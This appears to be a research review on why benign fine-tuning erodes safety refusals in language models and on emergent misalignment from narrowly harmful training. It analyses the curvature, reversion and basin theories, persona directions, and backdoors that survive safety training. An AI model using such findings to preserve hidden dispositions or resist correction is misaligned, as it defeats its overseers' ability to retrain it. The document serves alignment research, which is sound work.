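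## How updates that begin orthogonal to safety come to damage it

The angle between an update and the directions that matter for safety can change during training, because each step uses a gradient computed at the weights that the previous step produced. Training can therefore start at right angles to the safety directions and turn toward them later. Springer and colleagues developed a theory of this turning to explain why harmless data can undo refusals. Of two other explanations, one is based on the model's training history and the other on the shape of the safe region around an aligned model.

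### Why a random update should be harmless

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and they assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal. Close to the aligned weights θ*, a weight change Δ then costs about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

in safety, where F is the Fisher information for safe answers. Suppose Δ has length η and points in a random direction among n weights. If d directions each have sensitivity λ and all the others have none, the expected loss is

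½ η²λ · d/n.

Moving the same distance along a sensitive direction would do ½η²λ of damage, so a random update does only d/n of the worst possible damage. In the earlier example of a model with 7 billion weights, that fraction is one millionth.

Real fine-tuning does far more harm than the random estimate predicts. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps on ordinary instructions. They attribute the error to two assumptions, that updates are random and that the sensitive directions stay fixed. Their theory describes how the geometry changes during fine-tuning. But dropping the first assumption is enough to break the prediction. If 1% of a real update's squared length fell in the sensitive subspace, the damage would be ten thousand times the random estimate, even if the sensitive directions stayed fixed. The random model's failure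 is therefore not in itself evidence for curvature.

### How a path bends

A two-layer model with one weight per layer, u and w, shows the mechanism. Its output is uw, and it starts at u = 0 and w = 1. Fine-tuning teaches it to output 1, with the loss ½(uw − 1)². Suppose refusals depend only on w, so the safety loss is ½λ(w − 1)².

At the start, the gradient is −1 for u and 0 for w. Training moves only u, exactly at right angles to the safety direction. Once u is positive, though, raising w also raises the output, so training begins to move w as well. Let t be training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small t,

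u ≈ t, w − 1 ≈ t²/2, safety loss ≈ λt⁴/8.

When training ends, u is 0.79 and w is 1.27. The total update is at 71 degrees to the safety direction, although the first step was at 90 degrees.

The general argument has the same form. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. With very small steps, the weights move at velocity −g. As they move, the gradient itself changes at the rate −Hg, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg:

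θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½ t² Hg + O(t³).

If g has no component in the sensitive subspace, the first term does no damage. The second term can still point into it.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues call a model unstable in this way if it meets three requirements. Let P be the projection onto the d leading eigenvectors of F, which are the directions to which safety is most sensitive.

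1. Low-rank sensitivity: each of the d directions has a sensitivity of at least λ, and the sensitivities of all the others add up to at most ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so fine-tuning starts almost at right angles to those directions.
3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, so the path accelerates into them.

The factor F^½ is the matrix whose square is F. It multiplies movement in each direction by the square root of that direction's sensitivity. From these requirements they derive a minimum for the drift into the sensitive subspace,

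‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − √λ₁ εt − O(t³),

where λ₁ is the largest sensitivity. When the t² term dominates, half the square of the drift is about γ²t⁴/8, which is the fourth-power law. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 2⁴ = 16, and tripling it multiplies the bound by 81. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the drift grows in proportion to t and the loss to t², so doubling multiplies the loss by only four.

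Damage that follows a fourth power grows slowly at first and then steeply. Springer and colleagues offer this as the reason some models seem stable for several steps and then fail abruptly. The fourth-power law describes only the onset of the damage. In the two-weight model, doubling t from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the safety loss by 15.7, but doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the loss by 13. The growth stops once the model has learned its task.

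### Two problems in the derivation

The corollary that states the law gives a bound proportional to λγ²t⁴, which counts the sensitivity twice because γ already contains F^½. In the two-weight model, the component of Hg along w is 1, so γ = √λ and γ²t⁴/8 equals λt⁴/8, which matches the direct calculation. An extra factor of λ would give λ²t⁴/8, which is a hundred times too large if λ is 100. The proof in the appendix arrives at the correct form, γ²t⁴. Defining the coupling as ‖PHg‖, without the Fisher weighting, would justify keeping the λ, and the bound would still grow as t⁴.

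The other problem is harder to repair. The error in the approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ can grow as the cube of the distance moved. That distance is proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³, which for small t is larger than t⁴ (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01). The proof subtracts a t³ term, so its conclusion that at least a multiple of t⁴ remains does not follow.

It is still plausible that the damage grows as t⁴. If the starting direction has no first-order effect on the safe answers, the t³ term vanishes, because otherwise the divergence from the aligned model would be negative on one side of θ*, which is impossible. But other t⁴ terms then appear alongside the drift and could cancel part of it, so the size of the damage would not depend on γ alone.

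### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how harmful the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests were, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Alpaca, selected" consists of 100 harmless instructions chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
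|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, random | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K math | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

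They conclude that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful and that some degradation is unavoidable. Their scores contradict this for LLaMA with LoRA, where fine-tuning on summaries and math left the harmfulness score at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

The experiments tested whether the Fisher information F for safe answers is low-rank. Its eigenvalues fell off steeply in every type of weight matrix, but part of that drop was guaranteed because F was estimated from 100 answers. An average over 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, out of 4,096 here.

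*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared safety with another skill and found that the top direction held 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. Sensitivity was more concentrated for safety, but refusals are also worded much more alike than science answers, and that alone would make their gradients similar.

Springer and colleagues also tested whether overlap predicts damage by computing each finished update's Fisher-weighted overlap with safe answers. When all the weights could change, this score separated the financial, medical and openly harmful data from the ordinary datasets. It did not clearly single out the selected Alpaca examples, which raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. Math data had low overlap, like the other ordinary datasets, yet it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 for financial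 advice. Because the score also depends on an update's length, some of the separation may reflect how far each dataset moved the weights.

Under LoRA, the overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new leading directions to the weight matrices, which makes a Fisher estimate from the original model less reliable. This greatly limits the predictor, since so much fine-tuning uses LoRA.

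The experiments did not test the new parts of the theory. An overlap computed from a finished update cannot show whether training began orthogonal to the sensitive directions. Harmfulness scores taken only after training cannot distinguish t⁴ from t² or any other curve. The curvature coupling was left unmeasured because it was thought to require too much computation. It may require less than suggested, since Hg can be estimated from how much the gradient changes after a small step, which takes two gradient computations.

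### Other evidence on curvature

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* comes closer to a direct test. It fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, then trained it further on pretraining data and split each step's damage to the fine-tuned behavior into a first-order part and a curvature part. The curvature part mattered more when pretraining data had made up a smaller share of the fine-tuning mix. Curvature could erase the behavior even when the fine-tuning and pretraining gradients did not conflict.

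This supports only half of the theory. The curvature in the Pythia experiments is that of the loss on the old behavior, and it shows that the behavior sits in a narrow valley of that loss, much like low-rank sensitivity. The other half, curvature coupling, is about whether the loss on the new task bends the path of fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues also found that an update can damage safety without initially conflicting with it. They fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples, chosen either at random or because their gradients conflicted most or least with safety. All three sets broke safety to a similar degree. In the worst case across their experiments, the share of harmful requests answered rose from near zero to 85.7%. Springer and colleagues' results are less uniform. When all of LLaMA's weights could change, the selected Alpaca examples did much more damage than random ones.

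Guo and colleagues also tracked the sharpness (largest eigenvalue) of the safety Fisher. Alignment had reduced it by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, while the corresponding value for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They argue that late layers route harmful requests to a refusal and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing.

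However, the sharpening may be a symptom of the damage to safety rather than its cause. The Fisher was computed from gradients on fixed refusals, which grow as the refusals become less likely. For a single word with probability p, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so a fall in p from 0.99 to 0.97 triples the gradient and multiplies its square by nine. A model that is starting to lose its refusals would look sharper for that reason alone, although this does not explain why the middle layers became flatter.

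### Whether projections can keep up

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from the safety directions protects safety only temporarily, but the bending of the path is not enough to establish this. In the two-weight model, a developer could delete the w component of every gradient. Then w would stay at 1, u would rise to 1, and the model would learn its task with no loss of safety. Because the path bends, a single check at the start is not enough, but projecting at every step would prevent the damage unless the sensitive directions themselves rotate.

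They treat rotation as a minor correction to the bound, yet their case against projection depends on it. *SafeAnchor* (2026) measured how far the safety directions rotated in Llama-2-7B-Chat as it adapted to one domain after another. The average cosine was at least 0.87 between successive stages and 0.82 from first to last, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. The directions were therefore quite stable, though *SafeAnchor* updates its estimate of the subspace incrementally, which favors stability. Still, a cosine of 0.82 is an angle of 35 degrees, so an update orthogonal to the original directions could have up to a third of its squared length in the rotated ones.

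Recomputing the projection at each step avoids the problem. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that compares the task gradient with the current alignment gradient at every step and removes the conflicting part. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the two gradients conflicted throughout training. The harmful score stayed stable under this method but rose under other defenses. This experiment tested damage from direct conflict, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle a gradient that starts out orthogonal.

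### A pull toward earlier training

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, explain the damage by the order and size of a model's training phases. In their account, the long early phases establish the model's dominant behavior, and alignment training shifts the model only slightly away from it. Later fine-tuning on any subject tends to move the model back toward that behavior. They define a reversion direction that points from the aligned model toward a reference point for the earlier behavior, and they measure how closely the change in the model's hidden states matches this direction.

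In Poppi and Lukas's activation-space measurements, the cosine between the change and the reversion direction rose from 0.429 after the first update to 0.647 by step 20, then levelled off, reaching 0.648 at step 100. The share of the change's squared length along the reversion direction rose from 18% to 42% over the first 20 steps. This does not necessarily contradict Springer and colleagues' theory, in which the path starts almost orthogonal and accelerates, because a weight update orthogonal to the safety directions could still produce hidden states that move backward.

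All 24 cosines they measured exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, and two unrelated changes will often share some of them. Their intervention is stronger evidence, because blocking movement along the reversion direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss of task performance. The final cosine fell to −0.211 rather than to zero, so the blocked model moved opposite to the reversion direction, and some of the benefit may come from that movement. Poppi and Lukas do not claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

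An earlier theory, called elasticity, has a similar structure. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes it, each dataset pulls the model toward its own distribution with a force proportional to the dataset's size. Because pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data, a disturbed model reverts toward its pretrained behavior.

The direction of the change in hidden states seems to matter more than its size. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), the distance from the aligned model's hidden states stayed near 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) examines direction in guard models, which screen requests for other models. After Granite Guardian was fine-tuned on 2,000 ordinary instructions, its refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero.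 The part of the change inside a 32-dimensional safety subspace was 77% as long as the whole change.

Hossain and colleagues built that subspace largely from the directions in which hidden states vary most, and almost any training might show up there. In WildGuard, another guard model, refusals fell from 35% to 5% even though harmful and harmless prompts became slightly easier to tell apart.

### A narrow safe region

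In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the alignment direction as the aligned weights minus the unaligned ones. They describe the safe region around a model as a basin that is long in this direction and narrow across it. To measure its shape, they moved the weights of three models along the alignment direction and along the direction of an update from harmful data, and recorded how far each model could go before becoming unsafe.

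| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful updates were nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.00063. Yang and colleagues infer that orthogonal movement is what endangers safety, but almost every direction in a space this large is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction. That includes random directions, along which they report a wider safety basin. The table shows that a direction learned from harmful examples is dangerous, as expected, but gives little evidence about other orthogonal directions.

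They also consider the harmful updates more orthogonal than chance, because random directions gave a larger average cosine, 0.0085. Random vectors with about 8,800 entries would give that average, but vectors covering all of the model's nearly 7 billion weights would give about 0.00001. If the cosines cover the whole model, the harmful updates overlap with the alignment direction far more than random ones do, though the overlap is still tiny.

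AsFT, the method based on this view, penalizes the part of an update orthogonal to the alignment direction. With Llama-2-7B-Chat and a news-classification dataset that was 10% harmful, it reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On GSM8K with the same share of harmful data, unsafe answers fell from 56.0% to 14.4%, and accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not help.

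Both outcomes have a simpler explanation than the narrow basin. A cosine of 0.00063 means the alignment direction accounts for 0.00004% of an update's squared length. If updates from mixed data are similar, penalizing everything outside that direction is almost the same as penalizing the whole update, which keeps the model close to its aligned weights. Penalizing only the alignment direction would barely constrain the update. A comparison with an ordinary penalty on the update's length would show whether singling out the alignment direction has any added benefit.

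Yang and colleagues' finding is compatible with Springer and colleagues' theory. An update can be orthogonal to the alignment direction, which is the direction in which alignment moved the weights, and still lie entirely inside the Fisher subspace, which contains the directions to which refusals are now sensitive. The finding is harder to reconcile with a literal reversal of training in weight space, since harmful updates would then have clearly negative cosines with the alignment direction. Poppi and Lukas's measurements don't require such a reversal, because a model can return to its old behavior without undoing the original weight changes.

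### Whether unwanted dispositions would erode too

The Alignment Instability Condition can apply to harmful dispositions as well as good ones. For a backdoor, one would compute F on inputs that contain the trigger and test whether ordinary training accelerates into F's sensitive directions. If it does, the backdoor should erode as refusals do. If the training data never involve those directions, γ may be close to zero and the backdoor can survive. The theory is therefore consistent with both fragile refusals and persistent backdoors, but it can't predict either without a measurement of γ.

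The history account makes a firmer prediction, based on when and for how long the model learned a disposition. A bad disposition learned in a brief late phase should fade under further training, while one learned in pretraining should return after safety training has suppressed it. The narrow basin was defined only for safety. If the evidence for it mostly reflects distance from the aligned weights, the natural extension is that any disposition weakens as a model moves away from the weights that produced it, unless the new data support that disposition.

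Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether further training erodes misalignment as well as alignment. Their theory models the probability of an aligned answer and includes a symmetric rebound term, under which the further training has pushed a model toward either good or bad behavior, the more easily later training reverses it. They trained base models on harmful answers that made them misbehave broadly, then on benign answers, and the misbehavior dropped within a few steps. When they trained the models on harmful answers again, the misbehavior developed faster than it had the first time, even when the models' measured behavior had returned to its starting level in between. A disposition can thus disappear from a model's answers but leave something in the weights that makes it easy to relearn.

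The benign answers in that experiment directly opposed the misbehavior, so the experiment shows how quickly training aimed at a bad disposition can undo it, not what unrelated training would do. Huang and colleagues found that training safety-trained models on ordinary instructions was enough to erode their refusals, and that refusals learned from narrower data eroded faster. They did not test whether the same kind of training also erodes misbehavior in misaligned models.

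*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) found that a planted backdoor survived safety training without the trigger at four of the five Qwen2.5 model sizes tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Training that used the known trigger removed the backdoor quickly. The backdoor's survival counts against any general rule that further training erases the effects of late, shallow training. It fits the condition for non-interference better, because training that never includes the trigger does not directly push the model to change how it responds to the trigger.

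## The updates that make models broadly misaligned

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who discovered it, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. The rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

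Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports also produces emergent misalignment. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers apply a different judge or threshold to the same answers.

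Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether a disposition has its own direction in weight space, because very different training datasets lead to similar behavior.

### Whether harmful datasets push the weights the same way

Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, compared the updates from fine-tuning on several narrowly harmful datasets. The updates had relatively high cosine similarity, and their leading directions overlapped when measured by principal angles and projections. Interpolating between two misaligned models produced models that were also coherent and broadly misaligned. The researchers concluded that different narrow tasks lead to the same directions in weight space.

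Some arithmetic shows what interpolation can reveal. Suppose two updates share a part c and have separate parts a and b, so that τ₁ = c + a and τ₂ = c + b. The model halfway between them has the weights

θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂ = θ₀ + c + ½(a + b).

The halfway model keeps the shared part, c, at full strength and halves the separate parts, a and b. If c causes the misalignment, the halfway model should be about as misaligned as the other two. But the same result could occur if half of a and half of b together were enough to cause misbehavior.

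A high cosine between two updates should also be compared with the cosine for harmless training, because similar fine-tuning runs share much that is unrelated to harm. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compares ordinary benign data with benign data that weakens a model's safety. After 25 training steps on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the updates from these two datasets had a cosine of 0.62 in one type of attention matrix. In the 5% of entries where they differed most, the cosine was −0.06, though selecting entries for their differences lowers the cosine by itself. On those entries, the safety-weakening update had cosines of 0.13 and 0.23 with updates from two harmful datasets, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for the ordinary update. A large overlap between two updates may therefore include only a small part that is specific to harm.

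Summing misaligned updates gives weaker evidence for a shared direction than interpolating between them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summed the updates from four harmful domains and measured the change in the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It rose by 115.6, less than in three of the four single-domain models. Training on harmless data from four domains raised it by 115.2, and training on all four harmful domains together raised it by 128.2. However, summing multiplies any shared part by four, and an update that is too large may itself damage the model. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) found that merging methods designed to limit interference did the most damage to both trained and emergent behavior, and somewhat more to emergent behavior.

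The same data can push a model in different directions depending on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% with rank-1 LoRA, 1.3% with rank-64 LoRA and about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They also computed a "persona direction", the model's average hidden state on misaligned answers minus its average on aligned ones. The change in hidden states had a cosine similarity with this direction of 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning.

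By contrast, even full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers. When Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt that update from its leading singular directions, misalignment returned gradually as they included more of them. A rank-1 LoRA can be enough to produce emergent misalignment, but unrestricted training may spread it over many directions.

### One activation direction or several

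Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in activation space that transferred between models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice and, as Drake and Eberstadt later did, subtracted its average hidden state on aligned answers from that on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. They removed the vector from a hidden state h by computing

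h′ = h − (v · h)v,

where v is the vector scaled to length 1. Using a separate direction at each layer reduced misalignment in a medical model from 11.25% to zero, and using one direction throughout reduced it to 1%. The medical direction also reduced misalignment in a model trained on extreme sports from 20.2% to 4.5%. The medical model had nine rank-1 LoRA adapters and the sports model had 336 adapters of higher rank, so the direction transferred despite a large difference in training.

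In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that misalignment has several independent mechanisms. Hunter compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average vector for two medical models was at an angle of 100.2 degrees to the average for two others, one trained on profanity and one on malicious data. Projecting vectors from one group onto the other's subspace preserved only 5.6% of their squared length.

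In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer the partial explanation that the direction depends on the format of the training data. They rewrote advice as code without changing its content and compared the directions before and after. The table lists their cosines beside those from the other two studies.

| Training data compared | Model | Cosine | Results from |
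|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, two research groups | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | Hunter |
| Financial and sports advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | Hunter |
| Medical advice and profanity | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | Hunter |
| Medical advice and malicious data | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.08 | Hunter |
| Medical and financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 | Li and colleagues |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 | Li and colleagues |
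| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | Li and colleagues |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.46 | Li and colleagues |
| Financial and sports advice | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.57 | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Financial and sports advice, whitened | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Medical advice and insecure code, whitened | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.27 | Drake and Eberstadt |

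The dataset of unpopular tastes contains harmless statements, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet its direction was very close to the medical dataset's. Dividing datasets into harmful content and unusual style doesn't predict this similarity. Both datasets use a conversational format, whereas Hunter's profanity model answered questions about topics from random Wikipedia articles. Format may therefore explain part of the gap Hunter found.

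Format also affected whether removing a direction reduced misalignment. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, Li and colleagues reduced misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30% by removing the model's own direction. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%. They did not compare this with removing a random direction, so some of the rise could come from disturbing the model. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found that removing a code direction from a medical model did not reduce misalignment, while removing its own direction cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%.

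Differences in training and layers may explain more of the disagreement. Hunter trained the profanity and malicious models but took the medical ones from other groups, so the kind of misalignment changed together with the training procedure. The two medical models agreed closely despite coming from different groups, which suggests that the group alone doesn't determine the direction. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and these layers varied slightly.

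High cosines in ordinary activation space overstate how much two updates have in common, because unrelated changes in hidden states often share the few directions that vary most. Whitening, which rescales the space so that the variance is equal in every direction, almost eliminated the overlap between the financial and sports directions. By comparison, repeated training on the same insecure code with different seeds gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. But inflated cosines don't explain why the medical direction removed misalignment from Soligo and colleagues' sports model.

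Low cosines can also be misleading. Soligo and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter whose output direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with their misalignment direction at the same layer. Both caused misalignment, and by later layers the changes they produced had a cosine of 0.42. Something similar could explain why Hunter's profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective at steering the advice models, despite the large angle. The advice vectors were only 12% to 15% effective at steering the profanity and malicious models.

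The evidence is strongest for a shared direction among models trained on similarly formatted advice, and doesn't establish one direction for all emergent misalignment. These methods also don't explain some disagreements between results. For example, the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated in Olmo, but were the closest of six pairs in Drake and Eberstadt's whitened comparison.

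### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

Models trained on bad medical advice usually become broadly misaligned, though in principle they could become unreliable only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) investigates why.

The narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice only about medicine, was difficult to obtain. Training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The model still became broadly misaligned when good advice on other subjects was added and bad advice made up only one-sixth of the data. When the bad advice was diluted enough to eliminate general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

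They succeeded by penalizing changes outside medicine. The training loss was

L = L_medical + βK,

where L_medical is the loss on bad medical advice and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original chat model on questions in other domains. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

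A weaker penalty sometimes seemed to work as well, but scaling up the fine-tuned weights revealed general misalignment. The model had learned to be broadly misaligned, and the penalty had only kept this too weak to show. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the weights did not reveal general misalignment.

They then compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a trained steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

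**Efficiency** means reaching a low loss with a small change in the parameters. When each solution was rescaled to a range of lengths, the narrow solutions typically needed to be longer to reach their lowest loss on the medical training data, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

**Stability** means keeping the loss low when the parameters are disturbed. They replaced a solution x with

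x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise orthogonal to x. If y has the same length as x, the disturbed solution does too, and ε = 0.3 gives it a cosine of 0.95 with the original. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in all three forms.

The final experiment started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty, and continued training on bad medical advice. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters moved back to the general solution, and the model became broadly misaligned.

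The loss formula suggests why. If constrained training has converged, the two gradients balance:

∇L_medical = −β∇K.

When the penalty is removed, the first step of plain gradient descent moves the weights along −∇L_medical, which equals β∇K. This is the direction that most quickly changes behavior outside medicine, which the penalty had been preserving.

A possible reason for the general solution's lower loss is that it doesn't have to decide whether a question is medical. Suppose a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 on every medical question. A narrow model gives the bad answer 0.95 on 95% of medical questions, but mistakes the other 5% for non-medical questions and gives it only 0.01. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the general model, because the loss rises steeply as the probability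 approaches zero. For real models, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

In these results, the broad disposition is stable under the training that produced it, but confining it to one subject requires continued pressure. The results don't show that the disposition would survive harmless training. Huang and colleagues found that training on benign answers quickly reduced such misbehavior, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes the almost immediate realignment in its own experiments largely to differences in response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

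### Training against a persona direction

If broad misalignment depends on a persona direction, blocking that direction during training might prevent it. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. They projected the persona direction out of the model's late-layer hidden states throughout training, then evaluated the model without the projection. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. They ran each condition only once.

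Another experiment had the opposite result. Subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from the hidden states during full fine-tuning of a 7B model on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 24.0% to 51.2% in the first run. Over three runs, the average rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while random directions of the same size gave between 15.5% and 19.4%.

Projection and subtraction affect training differently. Suppose fitting the data requires a value of 3 along the persona direction. If each forward pass subtracts 4, the weights can compensate by producing 7. When the subtraction stops, the value rises from 3 to 7, and the model has more of the disposition than it would have had without the subtraction. Projection sets the value to zero whatever the weights produce, so the model can't compensate along that direction.

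Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast mainly to the data. In their account, the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code but part of a more distributed solution for openly bad medical advice. But the experiments also differed in model size, fine-tuning method and the operation on the hidden states, so they can't isolate the effect of the data.

Nadaf's results suggest that the effect depends on the operation used. Nadaf gave an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once with instructions describing a reckless speaker and once with instructions describing a careful one, and used the differences in hidden states to define a persona subspace. Projecting out this subspace throughout training on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Projection can therefore prevent misalignment from openly harmful advice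 too. But it also kept the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it did not separate the broad disposition from the narrow one.

Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect on misalignment (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without it). The persona component made up only 0.3% of the finished weight updates, and subtracting it after training did not reduce misalignment. A persona direction can therefore matter for expressing a disposition even when the weight changes that teach the disposition have almost no component along that direction. Weight changes in one layer can alter the persona direction in later layers without pointing along it.

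Nadaf's third edit shows that a subspace can still carry the persona after it has supposedly been cleared. Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the weights that write to the hidden states, then injected the persona again. Bringing the misalignment back took the same dose as before the edit, and about 97% of the re-extracted persona direction lay in the supposedly cleared subspace. These tests covered one way of translating activation directions into weight directions, so another weight edit might still succeed.

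### Whether the update only erodes earlier alignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes alignment training and exposes the base model's earlier behavior. On this reading, the update adds no new disposition. This explanation resembles the account of Poppi and Lukas, in which later training pulls a model back toward an earlier phase.

Giordani compared the base, aligned and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The base and misaligned models assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the aligned model assigned it a low probability. Giordani also projected the models' hidden states onto the difference between the aligned and base models. In early layers the misaligned model resembled the aligned one, but in deeper layers it became more like the base model.

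A third piece of evidence came from the gradients for insecure code and for the same code with an educational explanation, which were often orthogonal or opposed after Giordani subtracted their mean. The subtraction itself can create this opposition. If two equally large groups have mean gradients m₁ and m₂, subtracting their overall mean leaves (m₁ − m₂)/2 and (m₂ − m₁)/2, which point in opposite directions however similar the originals were. Nadaf, who did not subtract the mean, found that the first training steps on the two datasets affected misaligned answers in nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.99 across questions.

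The main weakness of the activation evidence is the lack of a comparison with harmless fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt supplied one by training aligned models on both secure and insecure code. In all of these models, the hidden states moved toward the base model, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 with the alignment direction. This happened with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, whether or not the model became broadly misaligned. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved them toward the misalignment persona. The persona direction came partly from the same LoRA models, which makes movement along it more likely to appear there. But that doesn't explain why other models moved just as far toward the base model and remained well behaved.

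Fine-tuning base models is a better test of whether misalignment comes from eroding alignment training, because base models haven't had any. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced 21.25% misaligned answers in the base model and 22.12% in the aligned one. Erosion can't explain the base model's misalignment, and it seems to have added little to the aligned model's.

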